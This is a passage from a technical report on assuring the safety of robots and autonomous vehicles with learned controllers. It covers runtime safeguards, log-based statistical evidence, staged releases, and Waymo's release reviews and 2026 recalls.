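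Kim also ran a scripted controller through 20,000 trials spread evenly over the possible conditions, half on each of two arms. Kim then ran another 10,000 trials on one arm, under conditions near the boundary between success and failure. That arm succeeded in 33.3% of its evenly spread trials and 63.9% of those near the boundary. The extra trials helped locate the boundary, for example by showing how much friction the arm needs to lift a heavier object. But neither percentage predicts the success rate in a particular factory, which depends on how often each condition occurs there.

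## Safeguards outside the learned controller

No feasible number of test runs can show that version B will injure someone less than once in 10 million runs. Developers in industry usually avoid having to show this. They let the learned controller do the task and base the safety claim on a separate function that is simple enough to analyse. They then claim that the robot will stop before it reaches a person, whatever B commands, rather than that B rarely drives into people.

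The separate function has to keep working when the controller fails. In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a safety system that runs on its IGX Thor computer. The computer's safety section has its own power, clocks and connections, and is physically isolated from the section that runs the AI. Agility is adopting the system to detect people near its humanoid robot, Digit. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that instead uses software to divide one small computer into two parts. The neural network runs in one part, while the other runs the safeguard and controls the motors, so a crash or cyberattack in the first part does not disable the safeguard.

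### Speed limits and protective stops

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of limit for robots near people. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as the robot has too little energy to cause pain or injury. Speed and separation monitoring allows no contact, so the robot must have stopped by the time a person could reach it.

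Nesti and colleagues built a safeguard of the second kind for a small rover in a corridor. A lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, checks for obstacles ahead and at 45° to each side. The safeguard caps the speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle enters the outermost of three zones and at 1 m/s when it enters the middle one. If an obstacle enters the innermost zone, the safeguard stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. The researchers set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. They checked the front zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between lidar scans.

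The side zones are less convincing. The researchers kept them small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They argued that small zones were enough because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The safeguard therefore depends on the controller it is supposed to guard against. When the researchers later doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the rover still finished the course, but they had checked only the front zones at such speeds.

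For industrial machines, ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a sensor's detection line and the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's assumed speed (1.6 m/s when walking), T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) breaks T into its components for a two-legged Unitree G1 robot that carried small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A light curtain (a row of beams) guarded the open side.

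| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 11 ms |
| Safety input reads the signal | 10 ms |
| Safety computer decides | 40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 39 ms measured, 192 ms allowed |
| Robot's computer reads it | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms |

The stated worst case of about 1.1 seconds is right only if the message takes 39 ms. With the 192 ms that the settings allow, the total is 1.27 seconds. A walking person covers 2.04 metres in that time, instead of 1.79. The required distance must also include C and any movement of the robot towards the person.

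A certified example is the MR-1, a robot arm that works without a fence. According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, and all its safety features meet performance level d. It reaches 0.9 metres and has a top speed of 10 m/s. The testing company SGS Fimko issued the certificate in February. Mantis's statement gives no detection rates or stopping distances, and the certificate covers the arm but not a particular workplace. If a customer fits a blade to the arm, the integrator still has to assess that use.

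### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets a machine keep working by handing control to a simpler controller instead of stopping. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha (2001). At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the machine's state a short time later if it carries out the command.
3. If the backup controller could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the command.
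4. If not, the backup takes over until the machine is well within the safe region.

Engineers work out in advance the region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup can recover. To do this, they need to analyze the backup and the machine, but not the learned controller. The monitor hands over too late if the estimated region is too large, and needlessly if it is too small.

Nesti and colleagues used this method to balance a pendulum. Their monitor computes an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control only when it falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly. They left out the prediction in step 2 because computing time was short and the estimated region seemed well inside the true one, but they advise other designers to consider it.

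Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, found that the prediction mattered a great deal on a real robot. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while they deliberately reversed the main controller's steering. In simulations based on the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by 5.4 to 11.4 metres. The equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays.

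Looking 0.5 seconds ahead reduced this to 3 violations in 129 interventions, and looking 0.75 seconds ahead led to none in 70. The researchers had to find the look-ahead time by testing, so the guarantee for the real robot depends on those tests as well as on the proof. If the interventions were independent, seeing no violations in 70 is consistent with a violation rate of up to 4.2%.

A network trained by behaviour cloning then drove an urban test track three times. The backup intervened about once per run, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The look-ahead time was 0.6 seconds, although 0.75 seconds was the only value that had worked in every earlier configuration.

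### Filters and control barrier functions

A filter changes each command as little as necessary to keep the machine in a set of safe states. This set must be forward invariant, which means that a machine that starts in the set stays in it. A state can obey the limits and still fall outside the set. For example, if the warehouse robot is 0.6 metres from a standing worker and moving towards him at 0.8 m/s, it still respects a half-metre limit but can no longer stop in time.

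A control barrier function b describes such a set. It is zero or positive for safe states and negative for all others. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give for discrete steps, each command must satisfy

b(xₖ₊₁) − b(xₖ) ≥ −α(b(xₖ))

where α is an increasing function that is 0 at 0 and never larger than its input. With α(b) = 0.2b, for example, b can lose at most a fifth of its value in one step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the learned controller wanted.

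Suppose the robot can brake at 1 m/s² and is driving at speed v straight towards a worker who is standing still d metres away. Its braking distance is v²/2, so a suitable function is

b = d − 0.5 − v²/2

At 0.8 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds and a controller that wants to keep its speed, the filter works as follows:

| Distance (m) | b now | Lowest b allowed next | Next b at constant speed | Filter's command |
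|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.384 | 0.40 | Keep the speed |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.10 | Brake at 0.53 m/s² |
| 0.82 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | Brake at 1 m/s² |

The calculation depends on an accurate braking figure. If a wet floor limits braking to 0.7 m/s², a robot that starts braking 0.82 metres from the worker stops 36 cm away instead of 50 cm. Engineers can use a stricter inequality that allows for errors up to a stated size, but they have to justify that size.

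A valid b is hard to find for complicated machines. A predictive filter avoids this problem by planning a backup route to a small, simple safe set at every step, but this takes more computation while the machine is moving. Jäger and colleagues also point out that a barrier filter may switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out the motors, and that conflicting constraints can leave it with no permissible command.

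### Learning restricted to safe controllers

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, April 2026) avoids the need to correct commands by limiting what the software can choose. The software uses reinforcement learning to select which feedback controller from a fixed table flies a quadcopter at a given moment. According to the paper's analysis, each controller in the table keeps the aircraft within a safe set around its planned path.

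The researchers tested this in simulation. In each 10-second rollout, the quadcopter flew to a point and hovered. They compared the trained policy with two that chose a controller at random 10% and 30% of the time, and one that always chose at random. Each policy flew 40 rollouts. None ended in an unsafe state, and the aircraft never pitched by more than about 19°. Training still improved the flying. The trained policy changed controllers an average of 27 times per rollout, compared with 987 times in 1,000 steps for the fully random policy.

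The random policy provides the most useful evidence because it suggests that safety didn't depend on what the software had learned. But 40 rollouts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, so the safety claim depends on the proof, which has a gap. It shows that each controller is stable on its own, using a measure of error that can differ between controllers. Switching between stable controllers can still make a machine unstable. As Jäger and colleagues explain, engineers rule this out by showing that the error measure falls at each switch or by requiring a minimum time between switches. Tsai and colleagues set a minimum time, but their proof doesn't use it.

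### What the logs have to show

With a safeguard in place, developers can use logs to test the assumptions behind it, instead of having to show that the learned controller is harmless. Many of these assumptions stay the same when the developer retrains the controller.

If the safeguard stopped version A twice an hour, the 83-hour warehouse log contains about 167 stops. Each stop gives a delay and a stopping distance on the actual floor with a real load. If every stop was within the assumed distance, and the stops were independent, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.8% of stops exceed that distance. The result also applies to version B if the brakes, scanner and loads are unchanged and B doesn't drive faster or corner more sharply.

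The scanner's detection rate is harder to measure because a person it misses doesn't trigger a stop. The developer needs a second sensor or staged tests to find the misses, and it takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

How often the controller relies on the safeguard depends on the version. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000 and version A relies on it twice an hour, the scanner will miss someone it needed to detect about once every 500 hours. If version B relies on it ten times an hour, that will happen about once every 100 hours. Ten hours of driving with B would produce about 100 interventions, enough to estimate the intervention rate to within about a fifth, whereas showing directly that B rarely injures anyone would take 250,000 hours.

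Developers can also use test runs to tune a safeguard, as Jäger and colleagues did with the look-ahead time. Zheng and colleagues expect testing to provide observed failures and calibrated thresholds for the monitor in a Simplex system. Developers should then check the chosen threshold on new runs.

### When the safeguard intervenes often

Römer and colleagues used a real robot arm to test controllers trained by imitation. The arm took blocks from a person's hand, put a fork into the mouth of a printed face, and sorted blocks while a person reached for others. Without a safeguard, the arm broke its safety limits 56% of the time on average, and at some point in every run. At those times the arm could have hit the person with too much energy, but it did not necessarily hit them.

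One safeguard slows or stops the arm along its planned path. In 120 runs the arm never broke its limits, and it completed 80% of the tasks, compared with 79% without the safeguard. With a control barrier filter, which can push the arm off its path, the arm completed only 43% of 30 sorting runs, compared with 80% with braking. The filter often moved the arm to positions that were missing from the demonstrations, and the network had difficulty recovering. Braking caused less trouble partly because the network receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs. The comparison covers only one barrier filter, and a different design might do better.

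Frequent intervention can also prevent a machine from finishing its work. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the most cautious filter reduced an imitation-trained controller's failures from 44% to 15% of runs. But it intervened 38% of the time, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. With a less active filter, 51% of runs failed.

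A log recorded with such a filter shows the controller and filter acting together, and changing either one can lead the machine into situations that the log doesn't contain. The developer therefore has to test the release candidate with its filter switched on. Tests with the filter switched off, in a place without people, can show whether the controller has come to depend on it.

### Harms the safeguard cannot sense

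A safeguard that measures distance does not prevent a robot from dropping its load, and a protective stop can cause a drop if the robot brakes hard enough to tip a pallet. To protect the person's eyes in the feeding task, Römer and colleagues limited the arm's energy to 0.001 joules, which a 2-kilogram mass reaches at about 3 cm/s. The fork could stay within that limit and still deliver food hot enough to burn the person's mouth. The lidar software on Nesti and colleagues' rover discards everything above the rover's height of half a metre. This works for an empty rover, but a tall load could strike an overhanging shelf.

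Engineers can sometimes add a sensor, such as a thermometer or a scale, to detect a particular harm. Other harms are hard to measure, so researchers have trained networks to recognise them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a learned filter on a robot that grasped a bag, with 15 runs per method. Fifteen runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. A learned filter may prevent many accidents, but the developer then also needs evidence that this second network is reliable.

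### Machines that cannot simply stop

Cutting the power makes a walking robot fall, a problem that Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". In the conventional emergency-stop system they use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The G1 has no equivalent. Its stop command goes to the manufacturer's balancing controller, which has no established failure rate and runs on a computer that isn't rated for safety, so the safety function still depends on complex control software.

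A harder stop isn't always safer, because an abrupt halt can topple the robot. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues cut communication with the G1 in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time, but 12 stops without a fall are still consistent with a fall rate of up to 22%. They left most of their other planned stop tests for later.

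*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a learned monitor that predicts whether a robot can still stop safely, so that the robot can stay in states where a safe stop is possible. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a simulated G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. When the robot can no longer stop upright, a controlled fall may do less harm, though not necessarily to someone standing beside it. Until ISO 25785-1 or another standard sets requirements for such stops, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the walking speed and adding physical protection against falls. A simple protection is to keep people at least the robot's height away from it.

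An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying until it can land. The Simplex architecture suits this case because the backup can be a complete flight controller, and *GURU* cites its use in aircraft and spacecraft. But the backup then has to handle wind and low fuel and choose a landing place, which makes it much harder to verify than a brake.

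## How a release is decided

Even with a safeguard in place, somebody has to consider the test results, open faults and safety case together and decide whether to put the new version into service. Waymo has published the fullest account of how a company does this. Its *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company carries out a review before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the review in May 2025. Each review covers one configuration of hardware and software, for one use in specified places.

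### Waymo's twelve criteria

The table sorts Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria by the kind of evidence they use. The last column shows how much each one depends on trajectories, including simulated ones.

| Kind of evidence | Criterion | What Waymo examines | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | System safety | Causes of hazards, and whether engineers have brought each within its risk target | Little |
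| | Cybersecurity | How an attack could succeed and what harm it could do | Little |
| Tests | Verification and validation | The risk left by requirements that have not passed their checks | Partly |
| | Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver | Mainly |
| Rates | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with a human rate | Mainly |
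| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Mainly |
| | Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations | Mainly |
| Review of events | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Mainly |
| | High severity | Situations that could injure somebody badly | Mainly |
| Tracking of problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm | Partly |
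| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and overdue repairs | Partly |
| | Field safety | New sources of harm among vehicles in service | Partly |

Some of Waymo's criteria concern the engineering work rather than how the vehicle drives. System safety work, for example, is complete when engineers have carried out every planned analysis and verified the resulting requirements. Because a completed analysis can still be poor, Waymo also assesses how broad and deep the analyses are.

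Impeded progress belongs on the list because a car could avoid many collisions by stopping whenever it was unsure. But stopping on a fast road may cause a crash behind the car, so Waymo estimates how much such stops add to the collision rate.

The high-severity criterion includes an attempt to judge whether the list of known dangerous situations is complete. One sign is how often engineers still discover new kinds. If discoveries become rare, the list may be nearly complete, or the test cars may just have been driving the same streets in the same weather.

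### Who decides

Each method has an owner, a specialist who runs it and proposes its targets. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the proposals, and the Safety Board approves them, with or without changes. When a candidate is ready, each owner reports on it, the committee drafts a recommendation, and the board decides whether to release it.

The targets have to be in place before the evaluation starts, because a team that has measured 2.1 events per million miles can easily persuade itself that 2.2 was always a sensible limit. Setting them early doesn't stop the groups from choosing lenient ones, though, since the same three groups set the targets and judge the results.

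Favarò and colleagues describe combining the twelve results by "qualitative aggregation" rather than by a formula. No criterion outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome. A single event can still block a whole deployment, and they report that this has happened.

### Approval with conditions

The board also decides how the release will enter service, using four controls:

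- It can leave conditions such as dense fog out of the operating domain.
- It can send the release to part of the fleet first, following a written schedule and with extra monitoring.
- It can cap the number of miles the fleet may drive.
- It can divide those miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

Suppose a release would cause one serious event per million miles in one city and three in another. If the fleet drives a million miles, split equally, Waymo should expect two events. If 90% of the miles are in the first city, it should expect 1.2. Capping the fleet at half a million miles would halve either figure. Neither shifting miles to the first city nor capping the total changes the risk per mile for a pedestrian in the second city.

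A phased rollout finds common faults much better than rare ones. If the first cars drive 100,000 miles without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million miles. The first phase would quickly expose a car that brakes for no reason every 50 miles, but it can't confirm a low injury rate.

Developers can widen the operating domain of other machines in steps too. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) divides a simple job for an automated shunting locomotive into four small operating domains. Its 56 test cases exposed significant deficiencies in the software.

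### What Waymo does not publish

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, distinguish an acceptance criterion from a validation target, the value a developer uses to argue that the criterion is met. The 2025 paper contains the criteria but no numerical targets. Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with a human rate, but does not state in the paper how much lower its rate must be or how certain the difference must be. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks.

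They also say the criteria are "not intended to be sufficient", because each depends on processes, tools and staff that they do not describe. Another company could adopt all twelve headings and still run a weak review.

### Expert judgement or fixed limits

Favarò and colleagues defend the use of judgement by arguing that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources. For example, there is no agreed way to weigh a security weakness against a car stranded near a motorway. Some measures are also less mature than others, so Waymo first uses a new measure for information only and may later make it part of the formal review.

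Fixed limits also call for caution because a good release can fail a test by chance. If each of twelve independent tests had a 5% chance of rejecting a good release, 46% of good releases would fail at least one. A developer can reduce this figure by running longer tests, but for rare harms, those tests would need more driving than anyone can do before release.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues for limits that must be met however good the results are elsewhere. He imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept this, despite the lower total. His limits therefore include ones on average harm, on shifting risk to an identifiable group, and on behaviour for which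 a human driver would lose their licence.

Koopman also rejects a single weighted score, because the weights would let better safety for one group offset worse safety for another. He and Waymo agree that no formula should combine everything into one score, but they disagree about whether a release can miss a limit and still be acceptable.

Judgement is unavoidable for deaths and serious injuries, because developers have to rely on substitutes such as near misses, and someone must interpret them. But the people who make this judgement at Waymo work for the company that wants to launch, and outsiders, who have never seen the targets, cannot compare the decisions with them. Koopman (2024) lists ways to increase public trust, including stating release criteria in advance and tracking the measurements. A developer can combine expert judgement with criteria stated in advance by setting minimums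 for the few things that tests can measure well. Experts may then refuse a release that meets the minimums, but may not approve one that misses them.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and the remote assistance that staff give to its cars. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed the policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed employees to check that the company applied them. They found that the programme followed a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) and satisfied the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2.

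The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) standard defines the structure of an assurance case but, according to its introduction, "does not place requirements on the quality of the contents". In its best practice, AVSC (2025) also asks reviewers to consider whether the arguments are credible and well supported. But AVSC is an industry body, and AutoVision News (2023) listed Waymo among its core members.

Waymo's announcement does not mention any check of driving performance, the targets or any particular release. An auditor could confirm that every claim has evidence without asking whether the collision target is strict enough. The audit can still expose missing evidence or policies that employees ignore. A team separate from the people responsible for the methods writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them are Waymo employees.

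### Aurora, Gatik and robot makers

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar decision for automated heavy trucks. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders makes a "holistic assessment". The one firm condition is that the safety case must be complete, or "closed", before driverless operation begins. The case can still be closed if a requirement fails its test, because the board can have the risk removed or reduced, or can accept it.

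At the end of October 2024, Aurora reported that the safety case for its first route was 97% closed. That figure shows how much work remains, but it can't be used to judge the remaining risk, because the open 3% could concern a safety-critical system such as the brakes.

Aurora has also widened its operating domain one release at a time. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*, the first release covered Dallas to Houston, the second added night driving and the third added El Paso. In February, Aurora (2026) announced the fourth, which covers the wider southern United States. According to a statement quoted in Human Progress' *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes*, the company ran more than four million tests before clearing that release. The number means little unless we know how much the tests differed and what counted as a pass.

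Outside reviews of these companies have been limited too. In 2026, Edge Case, a safety consultancy, spent three months reviewing the whole structure of Aurora's safety case but only a sample of its claims. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the consultancy says he does not influence its reports. TÜV SÜD reviewed the approach of the trucking company Gatik (2025), which calls the review a "preliminary assessment". *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) states that systematic ways of evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped.

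Robot makers cannot simply copy a driving company's limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* does not assume that one performance threshold or one level of acceptable risk fits all robots and uses. A limit for a robot that carries boxes may be too loose for one that lifts patients.

### What carries over after retraining

Waymo's reviewers combine tests of the new configuration with service data from earlier configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant". Koopman warns that every software update can make past data less predictive. Developers use change-impact analysis to decide which old evidence is still valid. They list every change, trace which claims depend on it, and then keep, recheck or replace each piece of evidence.

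The analysis depends on an accurate list of changes, so Aurora tracks versions of its software, sensor firmware, vehicle electronics and outside code libraries. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, so the developer should assume that all evidence about the controller's own behaviour needs replacing.

If only the network has changed between versions A and B of the warehouse controller, the analysis might look like this:

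| Evidence from version A | What it depends on | Use for version B |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner detection tests | Scanner, mounting, lighting | Keep |
| Stopping distances | Brakes, floor, load, speed, cornering | Keep if B drives no faster and corners no more sharply |
| How often people enter the aisles | Work routes and shifts | Keep, but check whether people react differently to B |
| Hazard analysis | Task, people and the robot's behaviour | Review for anything B does that A did not |
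| Protective stops per hour | Controller and surroundings | Measure again |
| Contacts per run | Controller and surroundings | Measure again |

### Regression tests on stored logs

In a regression test, the developer runs every new version through a fixed collection of recorded situations. Some tests only compare commands, while others replay the scene in simulation. Aurora flags each time an operator takes over and can later replay the event in simulation. It also compares the plans of future software with recorded drives by expert human drivers. Waymo's reviewers receive a "hillclimbing report" of frequently measured indicators, which shows whether a change has moved performance in the expected direction.

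The developer should compare the two versions' results case by case. Suppose version A fails 10 of 1,000 stored situations and version B fails 8. If 5 of B's failures are in situations that A handled, B has eliminated 7 old failures and introduced 5 new ones. B fails slightly less often overall, but one of the new failures may be worse than all the old ones together.

A stored collection of trajectories mostly contains problems that somebody has already noticed, and developers tend to train on it. They should therefore withhold part of the collection from the people who train the controller and add new recordings for each release.

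### Shadow mode

Shadow mode, which some fleets use to decide what data to save, can also test a release candidate. While version A drives the warehouse robot, version B, the candidate, computes commands from the same live sensor readings. The robot records version B's commands without carrying them out. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) classifies the method as virtual testing and notes that developers also use it to produce training data from human drivers' decisions.

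In forty hours of shadow mode, B would make 1.44 million decisions on inputs no developer had seen before. These inputs would include this week's pallets and lighting, which an old log cannot contain. The test also shows whether B, running on the robot's own hardware, always finishes its calculation within the tenth of a second available. The developer has to make sure B cannot slow A down or send commands to the motors, for example by running B on a separate computer.

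Shadow mode is still an open-loop comparison. B doesn't control the machine and can't touch anybody, so 40 hours without a contact are not evidence of a low contact rate, and those runs don't count towards the clean runs a safety claim needs. The developer can replay the larger disagreements in simulation to see where B's choice would have led.

### A limited release for version B

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driving companies, describes how testers add evidence from tracks and public roads to what they have learned in simulation. The warehouse developer can follow the same order. Suppose the regression tests and shadow running have left no unexplained fault. Before starting supervised runs, the developer writes down the release:

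| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In four named aisles on the day shift, at up to 0.5 m/s, version B touches a person or object in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, and a contact at that speed does not cause serious injury. The scanner, brakes and loads stay as tested, and nobody carries ladders or other overhanging objects there. |
| Evidence | 3,000 supervised runs of B without a contact and with at most 60 protective stops; 3,000 staged approaches to the scanner without a miss; measured stopping distances and contact forces |
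| Run limit | 2,000 runs by one robot, or about 17 hours, after which the approval expires |
| Stopping rule | Halt at the first contact, the first missed person, the first stop that exceeds the assumed distance, or the eighth protective stop within an hour |

During the supervised runs, an attendant follows with a stop button while trained staff walk, crouch and work in the aisles as the day shift would. If the attendant steps in and nobody can show that version B would have avoided a contact, the run counts as a contact. If the runs are independent and typical, 3,000 runs without a contact support the claimed contact rate with 95% confidence. A controller with version A's observed contact rate would pass this test only 30% of the time.

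A controller is allowed at most 60 protective stops in 25 hours. With 60 stops, the 95% upper confidence limit on the stop rate is just below three an hour. A controller that averaged two stops an hour, as A did, would have about a 93% chance of staying within the allowed number. At three stops an hour, the scanner would have to detect a person about 50 times during the 17-hour release. If it missed 1 person in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of missing at least one during the release.

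Lowering the speed from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s cuts the robot's kinetic energy by 61%. A heavy robot can still crush a worker against a shelf, so the force measurements have to include that case.

At the highest contact rate the claim allows, 2,000 runs would produce two contacts on average. Halting at the first contact limits the release to one, but only if somebody notices it, so the robot needs a contact sensor and the workers need an easy way to report contacts. The limit of one robot also matters because a second robot could hit someone before anybody halted it.

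The stop-rate rule should rarely interrupt a good controller. A controller that averages two protective stops an hour has about a 2% chance of ever reaching eight in one hour during the release, while one that averages ten has a 78% chance of reaching eight in the first hour. The warehouse's safety manager, not the development team, should decide whether the robot may restart. Retraining the network or moving the camera ends the approval.

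If the 2,000 runs produce no contacts, the developer will have a total of 5,000 contact-free runs of B. If the trained staff behaved like ordinary workers, these runs support a rate below 6 contacts in 10,000 runs. The developer could then apply for a longer release in the same aisles. The developer would need separate runs for the night shift, and would still not have shown that B is safer than A, which had 4 contacts in 10,000 runs.

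## What happened after release: Waymo's record in 2026

By Waymo's own count, its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2026 they drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times. The release process described above did not prevent these failures. The dates in the recall filings are precise enough to show what Waymo changed before each failure recurred.

### Closed freeway lanes

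An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if a remote software update can fix it. Waymo described the spring failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the November filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
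| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software. |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur. |
| 9 November | Three more occur, three days after Waymo narrowed the operating domain. |
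| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy. |

The April and May failures were different. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The April response included better information about planned closures, but that would not necessarily stop a car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard.

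The June remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved how its cars recognize construction zones, gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. A passenger had said his car sped up in a construction zone in May, according to the CBS News article *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

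The filing doesn't describe how Waymo tested any of this. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information about the cars' performance around construction zones, and a week later it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include that information. In the first version, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Cars were returning to freeways eight days later. Waymo may have tested the software for weeks before installing it, so the short interval doesn't prove that the testing was hasty.

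The conditions of use also changed between the two recalls. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. The autumn failures could therefore have happened because the June remedy never worked well, because the cars met new kinds of closure, or because a later software release undid part of the repair.

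The three entries on 9 November mean either that the narrowed operating domain was too wide, because it still included those stretches of road, or that the restriction failed to keep the cars off them. A safety case that relies on a restricted domain needs evidence that the machine stays inside it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. One of its examples was a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department did not specify a failure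 rate or number of tests in its published statements.

The hazard was not new. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 into unexpected behaviour that included entering construction zones. It closed the inquiry in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls (Asianet Newsable, 2025).

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

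Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no known problem of this kind before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

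The feature that caused the violations was already in the older release, so an engineer analysing the impact of the change would have had to trace the change from the prediction software to a rule about blocking traffic, and from that rule to children crossing the road.

Log replay should suit this fault unusually well. A stopped bus stays where it is whichever version controls the waiting car, so a recording of an earlier stop remains realistic as long as the new version also waits. If the fault appeared in 2% of such stops, replaying 100 of them would have an 87% chance of exposing it. Waymo may have run such tests and missed the fault by chance, or its collection may have contained too few school buses, but the filing doesn't show which.

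Waymo's monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation" according to the filing, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The last installation came eight weeks after the first known event. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as 2 million miles a week, which amounts to about 16 million miles over those eight weeks.

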